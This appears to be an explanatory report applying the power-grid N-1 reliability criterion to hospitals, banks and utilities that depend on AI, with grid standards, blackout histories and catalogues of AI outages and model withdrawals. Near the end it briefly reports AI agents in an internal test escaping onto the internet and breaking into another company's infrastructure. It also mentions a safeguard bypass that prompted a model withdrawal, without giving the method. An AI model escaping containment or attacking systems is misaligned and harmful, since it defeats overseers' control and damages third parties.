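# N-1 reliability and non-AI fallbacks for critical services

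## Why services that depend on AI need a plan for losing it

N-1 reliability is a planning rule from electric power engineering. A grid that meets it can lose any single component, such as a power plant, a transmission line or a transformer, and keep supplying its customers within safe limits. N stands for all the components in service, and N-1 for the grid with one of them missing. The rule exists because equipment fails without warning and a failure in one place can spread far beyond it.

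Hospitals, banks and water companies have begun to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems into services that people cannot do without, and those systems can break down, get worse or disappear. A fallback keeps such a service running, perhaps at a reduced level, once its AI is gone. A non-AI fallback relies on people, fixed rules or simpler machines rather than any AI model.

### How a grid copes with losing a part

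Generators feed power into high-voltage transmission lines, which carry it to population centres, where local networks deliver it to customers. Engineers call the customers' combined demand the load. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), describes each North American grid as essentially one large machine. There are four such grids, with only a few small links between them. Within each grid, customers consume electricity the instant a generator produces it, so operators have to match supply to demand at every moment.

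A grid's frequency shows whether supply matches demand. North American grids run at 60 hertz, meaning the current completes 60 cycles a second, and the US Department of Energy notes that the frequency shifts each time the load changes. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes briefly from the motion of the spinning turbines, which slows them and lowers the frequency. The Department of Energy warns that a large enough fall can permanently damage equipment and cause long blackouts across the whole grid.

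The failure of one transmission line can also overload others. Suppose three identical lines run side by side, each able to carry 100 megawatts, and together they carry 240, or 80 each. If one fails, its power shifts at once to the other two, which now carry 120 each. Protective switches disconnect, or "trip", the overloaded lines to prevent damage, and the power shifts to whatever lines remain. If the operator had held the total to 200 megawatts, the two remaining lines would have carried 100 each after the first failure, and customers would not have noticed it.

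A failure that spreads in this way is called a cascade. On August 14, 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio spread through eastern Canada and into New York and New England. FERC staff cite it as an example of the drawback of linking neighbouring grids, which otherwise helps because the grids can support each other in an emergency. According to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, having several routes for power means that the failure of one line or plant need not interrupt service.

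In grid engineering, a contingency is the unplanned loss of a component that the system relies on. The N-1 criterion requires the system to keep working within its limits after losing any single component; the three lines above meet it at 200 megawatts and fail it at 240. Contingency reserve is generating capacity that operators hold back to replace a sudden loss within minutes, and spinning reserve is the part already running and synchronised with the grid. When reserves are not enough, operators turn to load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid. If the whole grid still loses power, they need a black start, which is a restart from power plants that can start without outside electricity.

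### How far critical services use AI

Finance has the best count of AI use. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, published their third survey of AI in the sector in November 2024. Shelby (2026) reports in *The AI Resilience Gap* that around three quarters of firms in the survey already used AI and another tenth planned to within three years. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, accounted for about a sixth of the uses. Most uses involved some automated decision-making, though very few were fully autonomous. These figures are two years old and probably understate current use. Shelby describes AI moving into credit decisions, transaction monitoring, trading and customer service. In January 2026 the FCA opened a long-term review of AI in retail finance, and its concerns included the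 sector's dependence on a few dominant suppliers of AI infrastructure.

The evidence on health care is descriptive rather than numerical. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on AI and operations research (the mathematics of scheduling and allocation), distinguishes AI used for paperwork from AI used in patient care. Ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the notes, have already reduced documentation work and burnout. If a scribe fails, clinicians can type the notes themselves. Failure is more serious for software that sorts emergency patients, assigns beds or schedules operating rooms, because a hospital near capacity has little slack and a small disturbance can make its queues grow rapidly. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states that many hospitals also use AI to triage alarms and flag abnormal results,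 but it gives no number.

Utilities have been slower to hand over control to AI. According to the same post, power and water operators are introducing it for forecasting, spotting anomalies and defending against cyberattacks. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* explains that human operators still make the split-second decisions about routing and generation, with help from automated systems that follow pre-programmed rules. Researchers are trying out much more. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reviews AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks in several steps, for jobs such as grid analysis and dispatch support. It describes the evidence on their robustness as narrow so far.

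The clearest documented case of AI directly controlling equipment comes from the chemical industry. The forum post describes a 35-day field test in which Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, and the chemical company JSR let an AI system run specific plant units by itself. ENEOS Materials later adopted the approach. Separate safety systems could still shut down the equipment without the AI.

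Adoption figures like these do not measure dependence. A hospital can use AI on every ward without depending on it, provided its staff can still do the work another way, while a bank with a single AI model can be at serious risk if its payments service relies on that model. Many organisations may not know how dependent they are because, as Shelby points out, AI often arrives inside a purchased product or through a delivery team's own changes, and nobody enters it in the register of things the service needs.

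### A good AI system can still be a weak point

Most rules and standards for AI address whether a system is accurate, fair, safe and supervised well enough for people to rely on it. A smaller body of work addresses whether anyone has the power and the technical means to halt a system that is doing harm. Continuity of service is a separate issue, which concerns what happens to patients, account holders or water customers when the AI is no longer available.

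Stopping a harmful AI system is easy to confuse with keeping a service running without AI, since both involve switching AI off. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found that nothing stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. The percentage is rough because two language models coded the incidents, and when Perez audited 24 cases on which they had agreed, five needed correcting. Even so, the finding calls for more stops, and each stop takes an AI system away from the people using it. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic withdrew two models from all users because it could not otherwise comply with a US order barring foreign nationals. A service that relied on those models would have lost them even if they worked well.

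Dependence on an AI system also makes the system harder to shut down. An official who knows that halting it will close emergency departments has a strong reason not to halt it. California's legislature recognized this problem in a 2024 bill, vetoed by the governor, that would have required developers to consider whether shutting down a model might disrupt critical infrastructure. A working fallback makes a shutdown easier to order because it reduces the harm the shutdown would cause.

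One of Shelby's examples shows a less obvious way that a service can use trustworthy AI and still be unable to continue without it. Suppose a bank replaces the fixed rules it uses to screen payments for signs of crime with a machine-learning model. The model catches more, and the bank has tested it, documented it and put people in charge of overseeing it. The bank has done well on every measure of trustworthiness. It then retires the old rules, since maintaining two systems seems wasteful when one is plainly better. If the model now fails, the bank has no way to screen payments.

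Shelby calls this kind of dependency irreducible, meaning that the service fails if the AI is lost. If the bank had kept its rules up to date, the dependency would be degradable, because the service could revert to a reduced or non-AI path. If the bank could bring in another model or supplier in time, the dependency would be substitutable. The same model can fall into any of the three categories, depending on what the bank has kept alongside it.

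Good performance can make the problem worse, because the better the AI works, the harder it is to justify paying for an alternative. In another of Shelby's examples, a firm's AI assistant answers customers' first queries and a fully staffed contact centre backs it up, so the firm can carry on if it loses the assistant. But managers may trim the contact centre, one reasonable saving at a time, until it could no longer handle the calls, while the written plan still names it as the fallback. Shelby does not count a fallback on paper as a control unless it has staff who remain competent and practised.

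Average uptime is a sensible measure for deciding whether to adopt a system, but a system that works 99.9 percent of the time is still down for almost nine hours a year. The average does not show whether those hours come a minute at a time or all together on the night of a major accident. Under the N-1 criterion, planners instead assume the system is lost and work out what follows. An AI system can also degrade silently, answering on time while its answers get worse, so a service may need its fallback before anyone notices a failure.

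Dividing responsibility between teams helps to keep the gap open. In financial firms, Shelby writes, model-risk and AI governance teams handle trustworthiness while operational resilience teams handle continuity, and the two rarely share a register. A firm can therefore review an AI system thoroughly for fairness and accuracy without asking how it would manage if it lost the system.

### Who has proposed continuity plans for AI

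Several authors have now proposed planning for the loss of AI, and Shelby's method is the most developed. A firm lists the AI systems that each important service depends on, judges how critical and how replaceable each one is, sets limits on wrong answers as well as on downtime, and rehearses the fallback. The method builds on continuity rules that British financial firms must already follow. Its worked examples are stylised, though, and its ratings rest on judgement rather than a measured scale.

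Perez goes beyond finance and proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the public a minimum level of service while their AI is unavailable. A hospital might have to keep triaging patients, and a water company might have to keep supplies running. Perez says current law contains no such duty. The test proposed in the forum post is whether an institution could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week. The post distinguishes real fallbacks, which staff have drilled and leaders have watched, from fake ones that exist only in slide decks. Its detailed example is a hypothetical exercise at a chemical plant, so it illustrates the test but doesn't show how any real plant would perform. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, also lists manual fallback and service continuity among the things incident response has to support.

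These proposals leave open whether the fallback may itself be AI. *Into the next generation of digital protection* (Noam, 2025) calls for governments to require redundancy, recovery plans and regular stress tests. Noam argues that companies will spend too little on preventing failures if they do not pay for the wider damage those failures cause. But Noam also expects AI to do much of the protection and repair of other AI, on the ground that people are too slow. A second model can take over quickly and may do the job almost as well as the first.

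A second model may fail along with the first. *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency*, from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, warns that suppliers that appear separate may depend on the same model, cloud or connecting software. *Assured autonomy* makes a similar point about hospitals, where an AI that checks another often shares its data and blind spots. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail at once because they share a weakness or a supplier. A second model is a reasonable backup if only the first fails, but a service also needs a non-AI fallback in case both do.

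Nobody appears to have applied the N-1 criterion by name to services that lose their AI. The term appears in AI research on power grids, but that research uses AI to test the grid. *Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems* (2024) concerns how well AI models predict power flows, including when the grid has lost a line. In *GridMind* (2025), agents based on language models remove lines from a simulated grid and rank the most serious losses. Most of the models identified the same five lines and found the same worst overload, 137 percent.

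*Assured autonomy* comes closest to applying this idea to AI. It presents the grid's contingency rules as a pattern for AI in operations generally, with operators planning for bad events instead of typical days and deciding the fallback in advance. For AI in the grid itself, that fallback ranges from cautious changes to which plants are generating, to automatic protection, to controlled load shedding. But the contingencies in that discussion are storms, equipment failures and correlated outages, and they do not include losing the AI itself.

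The missing step is to add AI to the list of losses that services plan for. A hospital planner would go through the hospital's AI systems one by one, assume each one is unavailable, and check whether the hospital could still provide its minimum level of service. Any critical system that Shelby would call irreducible fails this check, however trustworthy it is.

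## What the N-1 test requires of a power grid

Grid planners have a written procedure for the kind of check that a hospital would need to run on its AI systems. In North America it is TPL-001-5.1, *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces the reliability rules for the high-voltage grid. The current version took effect in July 2023. Henry's *August 2026 NERC Update* reports that a successor, TPL-001-6, passed its final ballot on July 23, 2026 and then headed to NERC's board. The revision responds to an order from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) about solar, wind and battery plants, which connect to the grid through power electronics instead of spinning machines. FERC's deadline for filing it was November 4 (NERC, *Project 2025-04 Order No. 901 Planning Studies*).

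### Running the test

Planners start with a computer model of the grid as they expect it to look in the coming years. The model includes existing and planned lines and power plants, along with forecasts of demand. NERC requires planners to study peak demand in one of the next two years and in year five. They also study a period of low demand, when a grid has different weaknesses. They then change some assumptions, such as the demand forecast or a new line's opening date, to see whether the results hold.

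The planner first confirms that the grid works with everything in service, then simulates the loss of one element, such as a line, and recalculates the flows through the rest. The simulation must also remove anything that automatic protection would disconnect before an operator could step in, such as a second line tripped by the new flows, so the loss of one element can cause the loss of several others.

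The planner compares the result with several limits:

- **Ratings.** A rating is the most power that a line or transformer can safely carry. Many have a higher rating for short periods, because metal takes time to heat up.
- **Voltage.** Voltage has to stay within a set band. It depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Too little reactive power lowers the voltage and too much raises it.
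- **Stability.** Generators have to keep turning in step with each other, and any swings in power after the disturbance have to die away. The failure must not cascade.

The planner then puts the element back and removes the next one. A model with 10,000 elements needs 10,000 runs, which a computer can manage, but it contains almost 50 million possible pairs. Engineers call the loss of k elements at once N-k, and nobody tests every combination because there are too many. Even for smaller losses, planners may work from a list of the contingencies they expect to be most severe, as long as they record their reasons. The list has to include failures on neighbouring grids that could affect their own.

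When the grid fails a test, the planner has to write a corrective action plan. The plan may call for a new line, an automatic scheme that disconnects a generator, or an operating procedure. If it calls for an operating procedure, it has to state how long the procedure will be needed. Planners repeat the assessment every year. They can reuse an old study only if the grid has not changed materially since, and after five years they also have to show that the results are still valid. Under a similar rule, a hospital whose supplier replaces the underlying AI model every few months would have to retest much more often.

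The standard also covers equipment that takes a long time to replace. If a major transformer would take a year or more to arrive and the owner may not have a spare, planners must study the grid without it and then test further losses. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that a supplier might withdraw for weeks, because the service would have to cope with other failures during that time.

### Why planners calculate flows instead of averaging them

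Suppose three identical lines, each rated at 500 megawatts (MW), connect a group of power plants to a city. Their combined rating is 1,500 MW, but the N-1 criterion limits them to a total of 1,000 MW, because the other two must carry everything if one fails. In general, n identical lines, each with rating R, can carry (n-1) × R, or (n-1)/n of their combined rating. That is half for two lines, two thirds for three and 90 percent for ten. Spreading the work over more components therefore provides redundancy with a smaller share of spare capacity, provided they do not all fail together.

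The formula stops working when the lines differ. Power flows along every available path at once, and on high-voltage lines each path takes a share roughly in inverse proportion to its reactance, a measure of how strongly it opposes alternating current. Suppose all three lines are still rated at 500 MW, but line C takes a longer route and has twice the reactance of lines A and B. With 1,000 MW flowing to the city, the lines carry the following amounts:

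| Condition | Line A | Line B | Line C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All lines in service | 400 MW | 400 MW | 200 MW |
| Line A lost | – | 667 MW | 333 MW |
| Line C lost | 500 MW | 500 MW | – |

After the loss of A, B is overloaded by a third while C has 167 MW to spare. If B then trips, all 1,000 MW shifts to C, and the city loses its supply. A planner who only added up ratings would still pass this system, because B and C have a combined rating of exactly 1,000 MW.

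Together, the three lines can safely carry 750 MW, because B would then carry exactly 500 MW if A were lost. The planner could accept that limit or change how the power divides. Equipment that halved C's reactance would make the three lines share equally again and raise the limit to 1,000 MW without a new line.

The same problem can arise with staff. A hospital might have enough clinicians in total to replace an AI triage system, but the extra work would fall first on the triage nurses, and spare hours in radiology would not help them. Counting spare staff across the hospital would miss this overload, just as adding up ratings misses the one on line B.

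### When a plan may cut off customers

NERC sorts the contingencies that a grid must survive into categories P1 to P7, with P0 for the intact grid. In every category, the grid must stay stable and within its limits, and failures must not cascade. The categories differ in whether the plan may rely on load shedding to achieve this. In every category except P0, the standard accepts that customers whose only supply runs through the failed element will lose power. The last column below shows whether the plan may rely on shedding other customers' load.

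| Category | What the planner removes | May the plan cut off other customers? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P0 | Nothing | No |
| P1 | One generator, line, transformer, voltage-control device or pole of a direct-current line | No, with a capped exception |
| P2 | A line section that opens without a fault, or whatever a fault in a substation busbar or circuit breaker takes out | Line section: no, with the capped exception. Other faults: no above 300 kilovolts (kV), yes at or below it. Breakers that join two busbars: yes |
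| P3 | One generator, then another element after operators have readjusted the grid | No, with the capped exception |
| P4 | Everything lost when a breaker sticks during a fault | No above 300 kV, unless the breaker joins two busbars; otherwise yes |
| P5 | Everything lost when protection equipment without a backup fails during a fault | No above 300 kV; yes at or below it |
| P6 | One line, transformer or similar element, then a second after readjustment | Yes |
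| P7 | Two neighbouring circuits on the same towers, or both poles of a direct-current line | Yes |

A busbar is the conductor in a substation where several lines meet, and a circuit breaker is the switch that isolates a fault.

"N-1" is only a loose name for these rules. They are stricter than N-1 for lines above 300 kV, where the grid usually has to survive a fault and a stuck breaker together without cutting off other customers. At lower voltages they are looser, and a plan may shed load after a single busbar fault. The rules also treat the loss of a generator followed by a line (P3) more strictly than the loss of two lines (P6), probably because generators are out of service more often. A hospital could similarly grade its AI losses, deciding which ones patients should never notice and which ones justify postponing routine appointments.

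The capped exception took years of argument. NERC's early proposals let planners shed load after a single contingency if they documented it and consulted the people affected in an open process. Federal Register's *Transmission Planning Reliability Standards* (2013) reports that FERC rejected this in 2012 because the conditions were too vague and could lead to inconsistent decisions. FERC approved a tighter version the following year. In the United States, a plan may now shed no more than 75 MW under the exception. Planners must hold open meetings and disclose how many customers they would cut off, how often and for how long, and which alternatives they considered. If the plan covers the coming year and would shed 25 MW or more, they must also make sure that retail electricity regulators do not object.

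Hospitals and banks would ask for similar exceptions to a minimum service level for AI outages. They could meet almost any standard if they were allowed to lower it whenever the fallback proved expensive.

### Events that planners study but need not survive

Beyond P7, the standard lists extreme events, such as the loss of every line in a corridor, a whole substation, or all the generating units at one site. Others affect a wide area, such as a wildfire, a hurricane, a successful cyberattack, or the failure of a gas pipeline that supplies many power plants. If a study shows that one of these events would start a cascade, the planner must evaluate ways to make the event less likely or less damaging, but the standard doesn't require anyone to carry them out.

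The list includes the closure of one or more nuclear plants for at least a day because of a shared cause, such as trouble at other plants of similar design. A flaw in one reactor can lead a regulator or owner to close every other reactor of that design, even if the plants are hundreds of miles apart and share no equipment. This kind of common-cause failure is the grid's closest counterpart to the failure of an AI model that many hospitals or banks rely on.

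If critical services copied the grid's rules exactly, they would only have to study the loss of a shared model, not survive it. That seems too weak, because such a loss is a real possibility. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 affected every user at once. Services should have to survive the loss of a shared model, at least at their minimum service level.

NERC has already made a similar change for extreme temperatures. Its *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events* requires planners to design for extreme heat and cold. If the grid fails the standard's tests, planners have to produce a corrective action plan, according to Texas RE (2025), which oversees reliability rules in Texas. The standard began to take effect in April 2026.

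### Preparing for the next loss

Planners work years ahead, while operators have to run today's grid with whatever is in service. In the earlier example, three identical lines carry 1,000 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 500 MW each, exactly their rating. Nobody in the city loses power, but the grid no longer meets the N-1 criterion, because another failure would put 1,000 MW on a single 500 MW line.

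The operator therefore has to reduce the flow to 500 MW before the next failure. Operators usually do this by increasing generation near the city and reducing it at the distant plants, which is one reason grids keep reserves. If that is not enough, the operator may have to shed load.

Engineers write N-1-1 for two losses with time to readjust between them and N-2 for two losses at once. Under NERC's standard, the grid must survive the loss of two lines with a readjustment in between, which falls under P6. Losing the same two lines before anyone can readjust is an extreme event, which planners only have to study. Planners can assume a readjustment only if operators could finish it before the short-term ratings run out.

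In the European Union, Regulation 2017/1485 requires that, after a contingency, the elements still in service be able to handle the new situation without breaching the grid's security limits. In real time, operators must test the contingencies on their list at least every 15 minutes. After an actual loss, they must return the grid to its normal state as soon as possible and treat the weakened grid as the new starting point for the test.

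The regulation sets no fixed time limit for that return. It suspends the N-1 criterion while operators are switching equipment or preparing and carrying out a remedy. Unless a member state decides otherwise, it also exempts failures whose effects stay local. North American operating standards require an assessment at least every 30 minutes and give operators at most 30 minutes to correct a breach that could lead to a cascade.

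Before the regulation, European grid operators applied N-1 in different ways. Haarla, Mäkelä and colleagues (2014) surveyed nine operators in *Current practices, drivers and barriers for new reliability standards*, part of a project on whether to base reliability rules on probabilities rather than N-1. The operators mostly followed N-1, but in some situations they used N-0, which requires the grid to work only when everything is in service.

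The duty to readjust could also apply to services that rely on AI. Suppose a bank loses its main AI supplier and switches to a second one within minutes. Its customers notice nothing, but the bank no longer has a backup supplier. A grid operator in that position would immediately start preparing for a second loss. The bank could do the same by calling in the staff who run its non-AI fallback while the second supplier is still working, since they may take hours to arrive.

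### How the criterion became law

The N-1 criterion grew out of engineering practice. The blackout of November 9, 1965 showed why neighbouring companies needed to apply it together. A protective relay at a hydroelectric station in Ontario disconnected one of five lines towards Toronto. Its power shifted to the other four, which tripped within seconds, and about 30 million people in Ontario and the northeastern United States lost power. Utilities responded by forming regional reliability councils and, in 1968, the organisation that became NERC, whose rules were then voluntary.

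The blackout of August 14, 2003 showed the limits of that arrangement. Within about 40 minutes, three high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees, though each was carrying less than its rated load. A joint US-Canadian task force concluded that the grid was secure before the first line failed. But alarm software at the local utility, FirstEnergy, had failed earlier that afternoon without its operators noticing, so they did not know they needed to readjust the grid. About 50 million people lost power.

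The N-1 criterion protects a grid against a second loss only if its operators know about the first. The failed alarm left FirstEnergy's operators without that knowledge. A hospital's staff would be in the same position if their AI system degraded without their noticing.

The task force's first recommendation was to make the reliability standards mandatory, with penalties for violations. Congress did so in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act, and FERC certified NERC as the standards body in 2006. In 2007, FERC accepted the first set of mandatory planning standards, according to the Federal Register. These were largely the rules NERC had adopted in 2005, when compliance was voluntary. NERC later merged four planning standards into one, a predecessor of TPL-001-5.1.

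### What the test did not prevent

At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, all of continental Spain and Portugal lost power. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal lost 5,900 MW in a cascade that lasted about 90 seconds. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a 49-member investigation panel, which published its final report in March 2026. Experts from two unaffected operators chaired the panel, though it also included members from the Spanish and Portuguese operators.

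ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the blackout to several interacting causes rather than to one component: swings in power and voltage, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, differences in how operators regulated voltage, rapid cuts in generators' output, and uneven ability to stabilise the grid. Together they made voltage in Spain rise quickly, and generators began to disconnect. Generators disconnect to prevent damage when voltage gets too high, but if a generator was absorbing reactive power, losing it raises the voltage further and more generators disconnect. This was the first blackout in continental Europe in which this kind of cascade played a part.

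The panel identified ineffective voltage control as the key problem. It also tested the popular explanation that Spain's grid had too little inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning machines to resist changes in frequency. Solar panels do not provide inertia. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that the grid would have lost synchronism even with much more inertia.

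Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, concluded in June 2025 that the events "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". This is a fair description, since many generators disconnected within seconds, but it is a weaker defence of how the grid was run. Red Eléctrica had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and the weaknesses in voltage control that the panel describes did not depend on any one generator failing.

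Morão (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, blames institutions more than equipment. Regulatory barriers stopped renewable plants from using voltage-control equipment that was already certified, and market rules gave plants incentives that conflicted with grid stability. This is one researcher's reading of the panel's investigation, but it fits with Red Eléctrica's main recommendation that all types of generation help control voltage as conditions change.

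The blackout exposes a weakness in the N-1 method, which removes a component and relies on a model of how the rest of the grid will respond. In Spain that response was the problem, because rising voltage affected many generators at once. NERC's standard, which does not apply in Spain, shows how a test can overlook this. It specifically requires planners to simulate generators tripping on low voltage but has no matching requirement for high voltage. Its general instruction to simulate whatever the protection would disconnect could cover high voltage, but only if a planner thought to include it.

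A hospital could make the same mistake with AI. When testing the loss of its triage system, it might assume it could send patients to a neighbouring hospital, even though that hospital uses the same system and would have lost it too.

Customers' equipment can also respond in ways that planners have not modelled. On July 22, 2026, a fault occurred on the grid of Dominion, a Virginia utility, and protective equipment cleared it as expected. Data centres then cut their demand by roughly 3.8 gigawatts, about the output of three or four large nuclear reactors, Henry reports. The same month, FERC (2026) ordered NERC to write reliability standards for large computing sites by the end of the year. NERC's drafts would require owners of sites above 50 MW to tell planners how their equipment trips, rides through disturbances and recovers, and to update that information at least every 13 months.

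## Listing the ways a service can lose its AI

The components on a grid planner's contingency list have clear boundaries, and switches can isolate each one from the rest of the grid. An AI system's possible failures are harder to list because the system relies on several layers of other companies' software and equipment, and a failure in any layer can make it unavailable.

### Deciding what counts as one element

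Suppose a hospital uses a language model to help sort emergency patients. A nurse enters the symptoms, and the hospital's software logs in to the AI provider's service and sends the text over the internet. The provider runs a particular version of its model on chips in a data centre, which may belong to a cloud company or one of the provider's competitors. The hospital loses the tool if any of these fails, and what it must do to meet the N-1 criterion depends on which of them it counts as a single element.

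| What counts as one element | What the hospital needs to survive its loss | What could still defeat the hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model version | Another version from the same provider | The provider's whole service fails |
| A provider | A model from a second provider | Both providers use the data centre that fails |
| A data centre or cloud region | Models that run in separate places | The hospital's internet connection or login service fails |
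| A network or login service | A second route, or a model on the hospital's own computers | Every model makes the same mistake, or one order covers them all |
| AI models as a class | People, fixed rules or simpler machines | Something that disables the non-AI fallback too, such as a power cut |

A hospital could honestly report that it meets N-1 for model versions and still have no protection against anything lower in the table.

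A single fault can affect several of a provider's products at once. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across multiple models* (2026) lists a fault on May 6, 2026 that affected the chat website for the company's model Claude, its coding tool, its work assistant and the interface that other companies' software uses. The first and last notices were about 80 minutes apart. A bank that planned to use the website if the software interface failed would have lost both.

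Older versions of a model are not a dependable backup. According to Notebookcheck, an incident on September 3, 2026 affected seven Anthropic models, including the older Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6. Switching to an older version would have worked better in June 2026, when a government order covered only Anthropic's two newest models.

Sometimes the model works but customers cannot reach it. IsDown's *LLM providers status report December 2025* counted 22 incidents that month at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They lasted about 183 hours in total, though only one was major. Many involved logging in or the connectors that link ChatGPT to other software, and some connectors took several days to restore fully.

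Data centres are the layer that customers find hardest to see. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, competes with Anthropic and owns two large sites in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* notes that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all the computing capacity of one site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* says the other site serves Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor. A customer who pairs Claude with SpaceXAI's model Grok may therefore rely on the same building for both, so one failure could take out both. Grid planners treat two circuits on the same towers as a single contingency for the same reason.

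The safest way to write the list is to start from events instead of products. For each plausible event, the planner writes down everything the service would lose, just as a grid simulation removes everything the protective equipment would disconnect. An element is then everything that one event can remove, and the same model will appear on several lines. Each line should also record how much warning the service would get and how long the loss might last, because a fallback that works for three hours may not work for three weeks.

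### Outages

Provider outages are the easiest entry to support with data. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes a study by Ookla, which runs Downdetector, a site where people report that a service is not working. Ookla analysed 3.72 million US reports filed over the 471 days from January 1, 2025 to April 16, 2026. The reports covered ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two cloud platforms, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure. Ookla counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its median daily number of reports for the period.

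The four AI services had six disruption days between them in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, so it was disrupted on more than four days in ten. Gemini had seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

These counts probably exaggerate how much reliability fell. Claude received almost no reports in early 2025, which lowered its median for the whole period and therefore its threshold for a disruption day. As more people used Claude, a fault of the same size produced more reports and crossed the threshold more easily. ChatGPT was already popular and had a much higher threshold. It had only two disruption days in early 2026, yet it accounted for four of the five days with the most reports in the study, including one in December 2025 with roughly 68,000.

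Companies' status pages measure availability more directly, although each company decides what to count. The Uptime Institute (2026), which studies data centres, reports that Anthropic's software interface was available about 99.05 percent of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026. That means around 20 hours of disruption, a level the institute calls substandard for business services. Notebookcheck found that OpenAI reports 99.64 percent for ChatGPT, which would mean roughly 32 hours of disruption a year. A planner with no better information could reasonably assume that a provider will be unavailable 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year.

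Cloud failures should be listed separately from failures at the AI provider. Ookla's study includes a fault in an AWS database service on October 20, 2025, and another nine days later in the Azure service that directs internet traffic. Both disrupted AI services. A cloud failure is more dangerous to a hospital than a failure at the AI provider alone, because the cloud platform may also run the patient records that staff would need to work without AI.

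### Losses that somebody decides on

Grid equipment mostly fails by accident, and a crew can repair it. An AI model may also become unavailable because a government or a company decided to withdraw it, and restoring it then depends on negotiation.

Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 is the clearest example. The company released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. On June 12 the US Commerce Department suspended access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, citing a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, trained a filter to block the demonstrated method, and restored access in stages, finishing on July 1, Perez writes. According to an Axios headline that Perez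 cites, the company's notice was 90 minutes.

Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few services can have relied on it. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how much damage a withdrawal would do, but better evidence of how long one can last. A hospital might cover a three-hour outage by asking staff to stay late, but it could not do that for 19 days.

A government can also exclude a supplier whose models keep running for everyone else. The US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A federal appeals court upheld the designation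 two to one in September 2026.

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Most AI providers update their own models, so a government could use the same argument against others. The law remains unsettled because a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional a month earlier. Anthropic lists the Pentagon among the risk factors in the filing for its stock market listing, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

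Exclusion is a different contingency from an outage because it affects only some customers. A military hospital might lose access to a model that the civilian hospital next door could keep using. The civilian hospital could then take some of the military hospital's patients.

A provider can lose its own suppliers too. SpaceX originally said its Memphis agreements with Anthropic could be cancelled on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) report in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that, under the terms in Anthropic's October filing, neither side can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. Musk has also reserved the right to take the computing capacity back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Willison (2026) points out in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm. A hospital using Claude has no say in any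 of this and might learn of a cancellation only when the service slows down.

Providers also routinely change and retire models. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, then restored one of them for paying users within days after many complained. If a provider announces a retirement months ahead, the loss resembles planned maintenance on a power grid rather than a contingency, which is unplanned. The service still has to test the replacement before the retirement date.

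An unannounced change to the model belongs on the contingency list. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave GPT-4 the same programming tasks in March and June 2023. The share of its programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52 percent to 10 percent, largely because GPT-4 had begun to put formatting marks around its code. A person copying the code would barely have noticed the marks, but software that ran the answers automatically would have stopped working. An update can therefore break a service without making the model less capable.

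A provider may switch off a working model because of a security incident. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after learning that a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. In such cases, the provider has good reason to act quickly and little reason to promise when the service will return.

Customers may also have to decide for themselves whether to disconnect. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, AI agents escaped onto the internet and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez writes that 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test took part in the attack. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. During those days, a bank that used either company could not have known which supplier had the problem. The bank's list should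 include the case where it disconnects from a supplier as a precaution, before anyone knows the facts.

### Silent degradation

An AI system that degrades silently still looks as if it is working. This makes it unlike a tripped transmission line, where a working meter shows at once that no power is flowing.

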